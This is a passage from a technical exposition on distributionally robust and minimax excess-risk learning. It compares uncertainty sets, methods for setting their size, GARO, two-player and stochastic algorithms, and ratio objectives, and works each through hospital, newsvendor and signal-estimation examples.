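Freni and colleagues also show that the guarantee extends beyond mixtures when the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. Suppose that patients with the same findings stay an average of two days at one listed hospital and four at another. A third hospital where they average three days need not be an equal mixture of the first two, because its stays might all be close to three days. The model's excess risk there still can't exceed its largest excess risk at the listed hospitals, provided that the third hospital's average stay is a weighted average of theirs, with the same weights for every combination of findings, and that the model class contains such weighted averages.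 The model's squared error can be higher there than at any listed hospital, since the third hospital's stays may vary more.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Often the records don't include a patient's group, or nobody knows which groups matter. The developer can then consider every reweighting of the training distribution in which no point counts more than B times as much as before. The importance weight w(z) lies between 0 and B and averages 1 over the training distribution. Restricting the distribution to a group that makes up a share s of the patients gives each member a weight of 1/s. A limit of B = 10 therefore covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of the training population, even if nobody has identified it.

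The worst reweighting puts the full weight B on the largest losses until the total probability reaches 1, which takes a share 1/B of the population. The worst-case risk is therefore the average of the worst 1/B of the losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine of ten patients and 1.0 on the other, for an average of 0.19. With B = 2, the worst-case risk is the average over the worst five patients, (1.0 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 0.28. With B = 10, only the worst patient counts, and the risk is 1.0.

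Finance has the same quantity under the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) writes it as a constant weight of 1/(1 − α) on losses above the α quantile, so B = 1/(1 − α). *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) gives a second, "dual" form, which replaces the maximum over weights by a minimum over a single number ζ:

worst-case risk = min over ζ of ζ + B × E[max(L − ζ, 0)],

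where L is the loss and E is the average over the training distribution. To see why, note that the weights average 1, so E[wL] = ζ + E[w(L − ζ)] for any ζ. No weight exceeds B, so this is at most ζ + B × E[max(L − ζ, 0)]. The two sides are equal when ζ is the cut-off between the worst 1/B of the losses and the rest. In the example with B = 2, ζ = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.28 again.

For the largest excess risk, the developer compares h with each rival model g in turn:

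largest excess risk = max over g of the average of the worst 1/B of the values L_h − L_g.

This holds because subtracting the lowest attainable risk is the same as subtracting the risk of the rival that makes the difference largest, and the two maximisations can be done in either order. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) uses the same step for a different set.

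Suppose the only rival has a loss of 0.2 on each of the nine easy patients and 0.4 on the tenth:

| Limit B | Patients that count | Worst-case risk of h | Largest excess risk of h | Largest risk ratio of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Worst five | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Worst two | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.83 |
| 10 | Worst one | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.50 |

When losses are only 0 or 1, bounding the weights by B can leave the choice of model unchanged. The worst 1/B of patients then includes as many misdiagnosed patients as possible, so the worst-case risk is B times the error rate, up to a limit of 1. Below that limit, minimising the worst-case risk selects the same model as ERM, so the developer gets no added protection against a hospital that admits exactly the patients the model misdiagnoses.

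### Shifts in the inputs alone

One remedy is to let the weight depend on the findings x but not on the diagnosis y. This assumes that patients with the same findings are equally likely to be sick everywhere, which is called covariate shift. Suppose 30% of the children with a certain combination of findings have appendicitis and the model calls all of them healthy. Weights that depend only on the findings are the same for every child in this group, so the group's error rate stays at 30%, whereas weights that depend on the diagnosis could raise it by counting the sick children, whom the model always gets wrong, more heavily.

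With weights up to B, the worst-case risk is now the average expected loss over the worst 1/B of the findings. But nobody observes the expected loss for a given x, because most exact combinations of findings occur only once in the records, with one diagnosis that is partly a matter of chance. Agarwal and Zhang's theory allows for sets in which only the inputs shift, but they point out that this restriction usually rules out the closed forms available for joint shifts, which adds computational and statistical difficulties.

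The set also excludes the shift in the disease example, where only the share of sick patients changed. A patient with a given score is more likely to be sick where the disease is common, which contradicts the covariate-shift assumption.

A developer who has findings but no diagnoses from the new hospital can combine the two ideas. Freni and colleagues describe a set from earlier work in which the inputs follow the distribution observed at the new site, and the relation between inputs and outcomes can be any mixture of those at the training sites.

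### f-divergence balls

Early work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO), beginning with Herbert Scarf in 1958, considered all distributions with a given mean and variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set includes implausible ones even when data are plentiful. Later researchers instead used balls, which contain every distribution within some distance r of a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the training records. As r goes to zero, the ball shrinks to the reference distribution alone.

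An f-divergence measures distance by how far the importance weights w are from 1. It is the average of f(w) over the reference distribution, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights, and choosing f(w) = w log w − w + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The chi-squared ball has a simple effect on the objective. The reweighted average loss is the ordinary average plus the covariance between weights and losses, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights is at most √r, so

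worst-case risk = average loss + √r × standard deviation of the losses,

as long as r is small enough that the worst weights don't have to become negative. The ten losses above have a standard deviation of 0.27. With r = 0.25, the worst-case risk is 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.325. The worst weights are 2.5 for the tenth patient and 0.83 for each of the others.

An f-divergence ball therefore penalises uneven losses, so if two models have the same average loss, the one with more even losses has the lower worst-case loss. For a Kullback–Leibler ball with small r, the penalty is approximately √(2r) times the standard deviation of the loss, instead of √r times. The exact worst-case loss over this ball is the minimum over α > 0 of αr + α log E[exp(L/α)], where the exponential gives the largest losses the most weight.

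The choice of f determines which distributions these balls exclude. Kuhn and colleagues show that if f grows faster than linearly, as it does for both divergences above, every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the reference. If the reference is a set of 430 records, the ball contains only reweightings of those 430 children, and a 15-year-old with an unusual combination of findings that isn't in the records has zero probability under all of them. Total variation, with f(w) = ½|w − 1|, allows new outcomes but doesn't limit how strange they are, so a small share of the probability can go to the worst case imaginable.

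### Wasserstein balls and perturbed inputs

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with new data points, but these points add more to the Wasserstein distance the farther they are from the original data. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving a tenth of the patients by 2 units gives an average distance of 0.2, and so does moving all of them by 0.2 units. Order 2 uses the square root of the average squared distance, so long moves count more.

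If moving a patient by one unit changes the loss by at most s, a ball of radius δ can raise the average loss by at most sδ. The ball thus adds a charge for steepness, meaning how quickly the loss changes as the data change. The dual form for order 1 makes the trade explicit:

worst-case risk = min over λ ≥ 0 of λδ + E[max over z′ of L(z′) − λ × distance(z′, Z)].

The number λ is the penalty per unit of distance, and each patient Z moves to the z′ with the highest loss after subtracting that penalty. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives a closely related formula for linear regression with an uncertain table of inputs. If the table can be wrong by up to γ, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus γ times the length of the coefficient vector. Penalties on large coefficients are a standard way to prevent overfitting, and this formula also justifies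 them as protection against errors in the inputs.

The developer has to choose how to measure the distance between data points. With patient records, for example, the developer must decide how many years of age count as much as one degree of fever, and whether the diagnosis can change at all. In one regression example, Fiechtner and Blanchet keep the outcomes fixed by making the distance between different outcomes infinite.

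A small radius can also allow very large moves. With order 1 and radius δ, a fraction ε of the patients can move a distance δ/ε. Squared error rises by roughly (δ/ε)² for that fraction, so the average rises by about δ²/ε. This grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the worst-case risk is infinite for any positive radius unless the data are bounded. Order 2 avoids this for squared error because it limits the average squared distance moved.

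Adversarial training uses a stricter rule. Every input may move by up to ε, none may move further, and the model is trained on the average of the worst losses within those limits:

average over the records of max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + d), y).

Adversarial training uses a Wasserstein ball of infinite order with the outcomes held fixed. This set suits cases where each input may be slightly wrong, through measurement error or deliberate tampering with images. But every record keeps its outcome and weight, so the share of sick patients never changes. Adversarial training on the Regensburg children would not have allowed for the higher share of children with appendicitis in Düsseldorf.

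### Setting the size

Statisticians often choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability. For an average of N independent measurements with well-behaved tails, Kurtz and van Parys start from the standard bound that the error exceeds γ with probability at most 2exp(−Nγ²/(2σ²)), where σ describes the spread. Setting this bound to 5% with σ = 1 and N = 400 gives γ = 0.136, and four times as many measurements would halve it. For divergences based on likelihood, Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius r shrinking like 1/N gives the tightest valid confidence bound in large samples. The penalty added to the objective is proportional to √r, so it shrinks like 1/√N, as a standard error does.

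These bounds cover only sampling error, not distribution shift, which can be much larger, as the Regensburg and Düsseldorf records show. Considering only the diagnosis, 57.2% of the 430 children in Regensburg were sick, compared with 76.2% in Düsseldorf. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of all distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test against the data, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the records from the new distribution. For the Regensburg diagnoses, a test at the usual 5% level gives a radius of 3.84/(2 × 430), or about 0.0045. The divergence between the Regensburg and Düsseldorf rates is 0.087, about 20 times as large, so a developer who used that radius would have left Düsseldorf far outside the set.

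For shifts between places, the developer has to set the size from knowledge of those places. If the share of children who are sick rises from 57.2% to 76.2%, each sick child needs a weight of 0.762/0.572 = 1.33 and each healthy child a weight of 0.56, so a limit of B = 1.33 would be enough for that change alone. To protect a neglected group, the developer can set B from the smallest group that deserves protection. Past differences between hospitals or years give a rough scale for both, but only for differences of the same kind.

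Other methods set the size using observed results. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists resampling and validation as alternatives to confidence bounds, which can be too cautious. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error and uses that as the radius. One term in the training objective penalises large radii, and another stops the radius from collapsing to zero. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius based on how often the cost on test batches stays within the calculated worst case. All these methods need data that resemble the conditions of use.

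A set that is too small may exclude the true distribution, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. If the set is too large, the data no longer affect the decision. In the test problem of *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport*, a buyer pays 1 for each unit ordered and 20 for each unit short, and demand lies between 0 and 1. When the set is a ball of radius 1, it contains every possible distribution of demand, so the buyer orders the maximum regardless of past demand.

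An experiment by Kurtz and van Parys suggests that there may be no set size that both performs well and gives a useful guarantee. They chose quantities of 50 items to meet a requirement at the lowest cost under uncertain prices, using 4,000 simulated price lists for training and 1,000 for testing. Each uncertainty set was an ellipsoid of price lists around the average one. Small ellipsoids gave the best trade-offs between average and worst-case cost. Both costs got worse once the ellipsoid exceeded about 17% of the size needed to hold 99% of the training data. The ellipsoids that worked well contained no training points, so their formal guarantee applied to none of the test cases either.

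This is partly because, with 50 uncertain prices, almost every price list has some prices far from their averages, so an ellipsoid has to be very large to contain typical lists. The small ellipsoids still helped because they added a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the objective, much as the chi-squared ball does. A set can therefore be a useful penalty even if it doesn't believably describe what might happen, but in that case the developer can't quote its worst-case bound as a safety margin.

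### When nobody knows the size

Kurtz and van Parys also argue that switching from worst-case risk to excess risk doesn't solve the problem of size, and can make it worse. In their example, a company chooses where to put a service hub, and the risk is the average squared distance to its customers. As in the constant-guess example, the best place under a known distribution is the mean, here the customers' mean location, and the excess risk of any other place is its squared distance from that mean.

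The company has only a predicted distribution and allows for every distribution within a given radius of it, measured in order-1 Wasserstein distance. In the nominal solution, the company takes the prediction as correct and puts the hub at the predicted mean. As the radius grows, the solution that minimises worst-case cost moves from the predicted mean to the centre of the smallest circle around all possible customer sites. Minimising the largest excess risk puts the hub at the centre of the smallest circle around the means of all the allowed distributions.

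If customers could be anywhere, the possible means would form a disc around the predicted mean, and the excess-risk solution would be the same as the nominal one. With a limited number of sites, the region of possible means can be lopsided, so its centre, and with it the excess-risk hub, can be away from the predicted mean. In the instance that Kurtz and van Parys plot, the excess-risk hub has a higher worst-case cost than the nominal hub for every size of prediction error, including zero.

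This comparison is based on worst-case cost. The excess-risk hub is still the best by its own measure, since its largest distance to any of the possible means is as small as any location can achieve. It does this by performing well under distributions in which the customers are conveniently placed, and a company that wants protection may not care about those. One constructed map can't show how often this happens, but it does show that minimising the largest excess risk is not always cautious.

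Their alternative, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO), compares each decision with a robust solution that knows the size of the error. Let V(x, γ) be the worst-case cost of decision x over a set of size γ, and V*(γ) the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve over that set. GARO finds the decision with the smallest α for which

V(x, γ) − V*(γ) ≤ α × φ(γ) for every γ in a given range.

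α limits the gap in absolute terms when φ(γ) = 1, and as a fraction of the robust solution's objective value when φ(γ) = V*(γ). This is the same choice between difference and ratio as before, now applied to sizes of error instead of single distributions. On the hub map, the absolute version kept the gap below about 0.046 at every size, with a location that neither of the other two methods selected at any radius.

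GARO would not change the thresholds in the disease example. Suppose the expected share of sick patients is 10% and the error can raise it to any level up to 50%. Each larger set adds a harder hospital, and for any threshold of 0 or more, the hardest hospital in the set is the worst case. The gap to the robust solution is then the ordinary excess risk at that hospital, so the absolute version again gives a threshold of 0.46 and the relative version gives 0.56. The results can differ only when larger sets also add easier distributions, because excess risk includes the missed opportunities on those distributions and GARO does not.

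GARO does not guarantee a small α, and a large α means that no single decision stays close to the robust solution at every size of error. For one family of estimation problems with an unknown noise level, Kurtz and van Parys prove that α is at most 1 with high probability, so the error is at most about twice what someone who knew the noise level could have guaranteed. In the hub problem with customers on an unlimited line, both standard versions fail, because no α is large enough for the absolute version and V*(γ) is infinite, which makes the relative version meaningless. Kurtz and van Parys replace φ with (1 + γ)^q for some q of at least 2, so the developer must judge how fast the tolerated gap should grow with the error. The developer also still chooses the prediction, the distance and the range of error sizes.

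In the experiment with 50 prices, GARO had the best trade-off between average and worst-case cost on normally distributed prices, and its guarantees were tighter than the other methods' across almost the whole range of the test data. When a few prices were extremely high, some versions of GARO had larger worst-case costs than most competitors. The excess-risk method did badly, but the researchers could only run an approximation that considered the training price lists and nothing between them. The method and the theory are also limited to one-step decisions in which only the cost is uncertain.

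### A case for the bolder answer

In a revised version of their paper, Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that a bolder decision can be the right response to uncertainty. Their example is a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.10 and sells them at 2.00, so an unsold paper costs 0.10 and a missed sale costs 1.90. They drew 1,000 demand values from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and allowed for every distribution within an order-2 Wasserstein distance of 10.

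| Rule | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case risk | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Excess risk | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

A newsvendor who minimises worst-case risk plans for low demand and orders fewer papers than under ERM. Minimising the largest excess risk leads to a larger order, because running out costs more than having papers left over. This lowers the guaranteed profit by 1.02, or 0.6%, and cuts the largest shortfall from the best attainable profit by almost two thirds. When papers cost more to buy, the same method can lead to a smaller order than ERM.

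The example counters the claim that excess risk is too optimistic in general. It doesn't justify using excess risk for the hub, where the excess-risk solution did worse than the nominal one both when the prediction was right and in the worst case at every size of error. Before choosing between an ERM model and an excess-risk model, a developer can check for this outcome by computing the worst-case risk of both at several radii.

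Both papers find that minimising the largest excess risk can give the ERM solution, but they interpret this differently. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that when the loss is smooth and ERM has a unique solution, a small ball of radius δ moves the excess-risk solution away from the ERM solution by much less than δ, whereas the worst-case-risk solution typically moves in proportion to δ. The ERM solution minimises the largest excess risk at every radius if the loss is strictly convex quadratic in the decision and also quadratic in the data, the data are unbounded, and the order is at least 2. They conclude that ERM is already enough in such cases. Kurtz and van Parys, who found the same coincidence for the hub without limits on the customers' locations, describe it as offering no additional protection.

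Both descriptions fit mean estimation. The possible means lie symmetrically around the estimate, so moving the estimate would increase the largest error. Enlarging the ball raises the bound on the excess risk in proportion to δ² but doesn't change the estimate. The theorem doesn't cover linear regression with uncertain inputs, because the coefficients multiply the inputs before the loss squares the result. In that case, changing the radius can change the model as well as the bound.

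## Computing a minimax solution and what it costs

After choosing a criterion and an uncertainty set, the developer still has to find the model. ERM minimises a single average, which standard software can lower step by step. A maximum over distributions is harder to minimise because the worst-case distribution changes as the model changes, so improving the model for one hospital can make another hospital the worst case. The usual method turns Wald's two-player game into an algorithm in which a learner picks the model and an adversary chooses how much weight each distribution gets.

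### The two-player algorithm

Take a list of K distributions. The adversary picks shares q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1, the learner picks a model h, and the adversary receives

q₁(R(h, P₁) − a₁) + … + q_K(R(h, P_K) − a_K).

As before, the allowance a_k is zero for worst-case risk and R*(P_k) for the difference. Against any fixed model, the adversary does best by putting the whole share on the worst distribution, so a learner who minimises the largest possible payoff solves the original problem.

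The adversary has to move gradually. In the constant-guess example, guessing 0.3 has an excess risk of 0 under P₁ and 0.03 under P₂, while guessing 0.6 has an excess risk of 0.21 under P₁ and 0 under P₂. If the adversary always jumped to the worst distribution, the learner would alternate between the two guesses forever. An equal mix of them has an excess risk of 0.105 under P₁, whereas always guessing 0.3 has an excess risk of at most 0.03.

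For worst-case risk, the gradual version works as follows:

1. Set every share q_k to 1/K.
2. The learner fits the model h_t that minimises q₁R(h, P₁) + … + q_K R(h, P_K) on the training data. This is ordinary ERM with weights on the records.
3. The adversary measures the risk of h_t under each distribution, multiplies q_k by exp(η R(h_t, P_k)), and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The step size η controls how fast the shares move.
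4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, the developer keeps all T models and picks one at random for each prediction.

Agarwal and Zhang use this scheme for excess risk, with two changes. Before the first round, the developer fits a separate model to each distribution to estimate R*(P_k), and in step 3 the adversary uses the excess risk instead of the risk. Step 2 stays the same, because subtracting a constant from each risk doesn't change which model minimises the weighted sum.

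In the constant-guess example, with η = 1 and equal starting shares, the learner first chooses 0.3 because that guess has a weighted excess risk of 0.015, compared with 0.105 for 0.6. Each round with 0.3 multiplies the odds of P₂ against P₁ by exp(0.03), an increase of about 3%. After 65 rounds the odds pass 7 to 1, and the learner switches to 0.6. That guess has an excess risk of 0.21 under P₁, so one round with it cancels seven rounds with 0.3. From then on, the learner chooses 0.3 seven times for every time it chooses 0.6.

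Choosing 0.3 with probability 7/8 and 0.6 with probability 1/8 gives an excess risk of 0.21/8 = 0.02625 under P₁ and 0.03 × 7/8 = 0.02625 under P₂. Changing the proportions would raise one of the two, so no mixture has a smaller worst case. The better single model, 0.3, has a worst-case excess risk of 0.03. After 1,000 rounds, including the long opening run of 0.3, the algorithm's mixture has a worst-case excess risk of about 0.0265.

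When the adversary uses risk instead of excess risk, the noise in P₂ determines the outcome. The guess of 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 under P₁ and 0.29 under P₂, so each round multiplies the odds of P₂ by exp(0.25), and the learner switches to 0.6 after only 8 rounds. The risk of 0.6 is still slightly higher under P₂ (0.26) than under P₁ (0.25), so the odds keep rising and the learner never returns to 0.3.

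### How many rounds

Let V be the lowest worst-case excess risk that any mixture can achieve, which is 0.02625 in the example. The learner replies to shares that are already fixed, so the payoff in each round is at most V. The adversary's exponential rule also has a known guarantee. With η = √(ln K / (B²T)), its average payoff falls short of what the best fixed distribution would have given by at most 2B√(ln K / T). Here B is the largest importance weight, and all losses lie between 0 and 1. Combining the two facts gives

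largest excess risk of the mixture ≤ V + 2B√(ln K / T).

Proposition 12 in Agarwal and Zhang's paper states this result without V, although the proof in the appendix includes it. The proposition also bounds the average of each model's own worst case, which is a larger quantity than the argument supports. In the example, that average is 0.03 × 7/8 + 0.21 × 1/8 = 0.0525, twice the worst-case excess risk of the mixture. Neither number can approach zero, although the printed bound would require both to do so.

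Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. If ten hospitals supply equal numbers of records, B = 10, and guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about 9.2 million rounds. If the developer instead computes each hospital's risk directly as an average of losses between 0 and 1, the payoffs never exceed 1, so the same argument holds with 1 in place of B. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 then takes about 92,000 rounds, each with its own ERM fit.

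Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds for n training records, so that stopping early adds no more error than the limited data does. For the 430 children in Regensburg, this would mean 184,900 fits. The suggestion applies to their most favourable case, in which the error from limited data falls like 1/n. If that error falls only like 1/√n, about n rounds are enough. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of K, but the work per round grows in proportion to K, because the adversary has to measure the risk under every distribution. Agarwal and Zhang consider the method practical for modest K and leave large K as an open question.

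These guarantees cover even the worst-case problem, and the step size that comes with them is very small. For 1,000 rounds with K = 2 and B = 1, it is 0.026 instead of 1. With that step size, the learner in the constant-guess example would choose 0.3 in all 1,000 rounds. The result would still satisfy the guarantee, which only requires it to be within 0.053 of V.

A developer can often stop much earlier by checking the gap between a lower and an upper bound on V. For any shares q, the lowest weighted excess risk the learner can achieve is at most V, and the largest excess risk of the current mixture is at least V. With equal shares and the single guess 0.3, the bounds are 0.015 and 0.03. With shares of 1/8 and 7/8 and the mixture from 1,000 rounds, the bounds are 0.02625 and about 0.0265, so further training could reduce the largest excess risk by at most about 0.00025.

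### Why the answer may have to be random

The game gives a guarantee for a mixture of models, which may not hold for any single model. Agarwal and Zhang write the best single model's objective as equal to the best mixture's, but in their two-model example the values are 0.03 for the single model and 0.02625 for the mixture. The two values are equal when the class of models is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, and the loss is a convex function of the prediction. Under every distribution, the averaged model's risk is then no higher than the average of the individual models' risks, so the developer can use it in place of the mixture.

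For squared error, averaging the guesses strictly lowers the risk. The average guess, 7/8 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.3375, has a risk only 0.0164 above each of the original benchmarks. Allowing every guess between 0.3 and 0.6 also changes a benchmark, because the guess 0.5 becomes available and lowers R*(P₂) from 0.26 to 0.25. Measured against the new benchmarks, the best choice is a single guess of 0.35, which has an excess risk of 0.0225 under each distribution, and no mixture improves on it.

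If the class isn't convex, the developer has to keep the mixture or accept a larger worst case. Drawing a new model for every patient brings a hospital's average result close to the guarantee after enough patients, but drawing one model and installing it permanently does not. In the example, a hospital that drew once would have a one-in-eight chance of permanently installing 0.6, which has an excess risk of 0.21 under P₁. Random diagnoses are also hard to explain to a patient or an auditor, since two people with identical findings can get different answers.

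### Estimating the best attainable risk

Unlike worst-case risk, excess risk and the ratio both require R*(P_k), which has to be found by solving another training problem. If every estimate of R*(P_k) is within e of the true value, the model that minimises the largest estimated excess risk has a true largest excess risk at most 2e above the optimum. The ratio is far more sensitive to estimation error when R*(P_k) is small. For example, estimating R*(P_k) as 0.02 when it is 0.01 halves the ratio.

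A developer usually estimates R*(P_k) by training a reference model for distribution k and testing it on fresh data. This estimate tends to be too high because an imperfect reference model has a higher risk than the best one. If a hospital's reference model is badly trained, the hospital's excess risk looks smaller than it is, and the adversary gives the hospital too little weight. This is most likely to happen to hospitals with few records.

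Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replaced the full ERM fit in each round with a small step based on a few samples. (Their first author is Lijun Zhang, whereas Agarwal's co-author is Tong Zhang.) Their simplest method has three stages:

1. For each distribution, train a separate reference model with T small steps, using one new sample per step.
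2. Draw another T samples from each distribution and average the reference model's losses on them. The result is an estimate of R*(P_k).
3. Treat these estimates as constants and play the game for T steps. In each step, draw one sample from every distribution, move the main model slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and update the shares as before.

The steps use stochastic mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that allows different measures of step length. For the shares, it gives exactly the exponential update in the two-player algorithm. The method uses 3KT samples, and its error shrinks like √(ln K / T), the same order as for worst-case risk. Estimating the best attainable risks therefore only multiplies the number of samples by a constant.

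The second stage is optional, because the developer can instead keep the reference models and compare losses on the same sample in the third stage. Including the second stage saves memory, since the developer then has to keep only one number per distribution. Either way, the developer has to fix T in advance and has no usable model until the last stage.

### The anytime method and its biased gradient

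To avoid those two restrictions, Zhang and colleagues run the stages at the same time. In each round, the algorithm draws one sample from every distribution and uses it for three updates. Each reference model takes a step towards lower loss on its own distribution's sample. The main model takes a step towards lower weighted loss on all K samples. The algorithm then multiplies each share q_k by the exponential of η times

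loss of the main model on sample k − loss of reference model k on sample k,

and rescales the shares. The developer can stop after any round and use a weighted average of the main models so far, with more weight on rounds that had larger steps.

The main model's update is unbiased, meaning that its random errors average out to zero, but the update of the shares is biased. The difference in losses should average R(h, P_k) − R*(P_k). Instead, it averages R(h, P_k) minus the reference model's risk, which is too small by the reference model's excess risk. More samples per round would reduce the noise but not this bias, so the standard convergence theorems for such games don't apply.

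The bias stays under control because the reference models keep improving. Let D measure the size of the space of model parameters and G the largest gradient of the loss. Zhang and colleagues bound a reference model's expected excess risk after t rounds by

DG(3 + ln t) / (4(√(t + 1) − 1)).

With DG = 1, the bound is 0.21 after 100 rounds, 0.031 after 10,000 and 0.0042 after a million. Early rounds have a large bias, but they make up a shrinking part of the weighted average. In round j, the step size and the bias are each roughly proportional to 1/√j, so their product is roughly proportional to 1/j, and the sum of these products over t rounds grows only like a power of ln t. The step sizes add up to about 2√t. Dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the step sizes gives an error of order 1/√t times a power of ln t. An unbiased method would also have an error of order 1/√t, so the bias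 adds only the logarithmic factors.

This argument would fail if a distribution's reference model stopped improving before it reached the best attainable risk. If its risk stayed 0.02 above that level, the algorithm would underrate the distribution by 0.02 in every later round. The theorem rules this out by assuming that all the risks are convex functions of the model's parameters with bounded gradients, and that the parameters themselves are bounded.

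When K is large, storing K reference models can take too much storage. Zhang and colleagues suggest using one reference model for all distributions, perhaps the one with the lowest average risk across them. If that model has the lowest average risk in the class being optimized over, it is already a solution. Its largest difference in risk from the reference is zero, and every other model must do at least as badly as the reference on some distribution, because none has a lower average risk. A shared reference can only lead to a different model if it comes from a smaller class, has had less training, or minimizes some other objective.

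### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithms with linear classifiers, for which the convexity assumptions hold. They simulated one data set from six distributions with 1,000 inputs and similar true classifiers, flipping 5% to 30% of the labels depending on the distribution. The other was the Adult data set, which covers 48,842 people in six groups defined by race and sex, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. They measured how long their methods and Agarwal and Zhang's took to reduce the largest excess risk to a target.

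| Data | Target | Game with full ERM fits | Small-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.05 | 1,470.5 seconds | 255.0 seconds |
| Adult | 0.03 | 141.6 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Simulated, unequal sample sizes | 0.12 (weighted) | 78.5 seconds | 20.3 seconds |

The small-step methods were about four to seven times as fast. They also don't need to store the training data, because they can discard each sample after using it.

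The researchers then compared the anytime and three-stage methods, with T set to 20,000 for the simulated data and 2,000 for Adult. The three-stage method reduced the largest excess risk quickly at first. Past the preset number of steps, it stalled or got slightly worse, because its step size was suited to that number. The anytime method kept improving and ended with a lower largest excess risk. The plots start at the third stage, so they leave out the samples the three-stage method had already used and understate how many it needed for its fast start.

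A comparison with group DRO gave the results expected from the constant-guess example. On the simulated data, group DRO had lower risk than the excess-risk method on the two distributions with the most flipped labels and higher risk on the other four. On Adult, group DRO did slightly better on the three groups with the highest risks. It also reduced risk more per second, since it has no reference models to train.

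A two-stage method handles distributions with different numbers of samples. It uses half of each distribution's samples to fit that distribution's reference model. In the game, distributions with more samples contribute more of them per round, which makes their estimates less noisy, and their excess risk gets more weight in the objective. The simulated distributions had from 5,000 to 30,000 samples, so the formula weights excess risk on the largest about 2.4 times as heavily as on the smallest. The two-stage method gave nearly the same risk on the smallest distribution as running the anytime method until that distribution's samples ran out, and lower risk on all the others.

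The researchers left Adult out of the timing comparison with unequal samples because the groups were too small to estimate R*(P_k) accurately. The smallest had 364 people for training and 364 for testing. This is a serious limitation for the method's main purpose, since small groups are often the ones a developer wants to protect. The timings show that small steps save a lot of computation for linear models, but six distributions and two data sets provide little evidence about other settings.

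### Solving for the ratio

If the developer knows every R*(P_k) and none is zero, they can minimise the largest ratio by running group DRO with rescaled losses. Multiplying every loss under P_k by 1/R*(P_k) changes the risk from R(h, P_k) to R(h, P_k)/R*(P_k), which is the ratio. In the disease example, errors at the hospital where 10% of patients are sick get a weight of 1/0.070, or about 14, and errors at the hospital where 50% are sick get a weight of 1/0.159, or about 6.

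Rescaling can greatly increase the number of rounds, because payoffs can be as large as 1 divided by the smallest best attainable risk. With two hospitals and a smallest best attainable risk of 0.01, payoffs can reach 100, and guaranteeing the largest ratio to within 0.1 takes about 2.8 million rounds.

The alternative is to search over a bound γ on the ratio. For a fixed γ, the developer finds the model that minimises the largest value of

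R(h, P) − γR*(P).

The result, t(γ), is zero or less exactly when some model has a risk ratio of at most γ under every distribution. Raising γ never increases t(γ), so the developer can find the smallest achievable γ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the constant-guess example, the guess of 0.3 gives t(1.1) = 0.004, so a ratio of 1.1 is not achievable, and t(1.2) = −0.008, so 1.2 is. The search converges to 0.29/0.26, or about 1.115. Ten halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about 1,000, and each requires solving a difference problem with γR* in place of R*.

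Eldar and Merhav solve their signal-estimation problem this way. After a change of coordinates, the signal has m separate components. Component i has an unknown variance v_i between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i, and a known noise variance of 1/λ_i. The estimator multiplies the measurement of component i by a factor d_i. Its total error and the best attainable error are

error = sum over i of d_i²/λ_i + v_i(1 − d_i)²,

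best attainable error = sum over i of v_i/(1 + λ_i v_i).

The ratio of these sums is awkward because every component affects both the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting γ times the second sum from the first gives a single sum in which each component has its own term, so the worst v_i can be found one component at a time. The best factor for a given γ is

d_i = 1 − √γ / √((1 + λ_i l_i)(1 + λ_i u_i)),

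as long as γ is at most (1 + λ_i u_i)/(1 + λ_i l_i). For larger γ, the factor is the ordinary best one for a signal with variance l_i. Setting γ = 1 gives the solution for the difference.

For the earlier receiver with one signal of variance between 1 and 7 and noise of variance 1, the formulas reduce to d = 1 − √γ/4 and t(γ) = 1 − 0.5√γ − 0.375γ.

| Bound γ | Factor d | t(γ) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
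| 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.125 | Raise γ |
| 1.500 | 0.694 | −0.175 | Lower γ |
| 1.250 | 0.720 | −0.028 | Lower γ |
| 1.125 | 0.735 | 0.048 | Raise γ |
| 1.204 | 0.726 | 0.000 | Stop |

The first row is the estimator for the difference, whose largest excess error is 0.125. The last row is the ratio estimator, whose error is at most about 20% above the best attainable.

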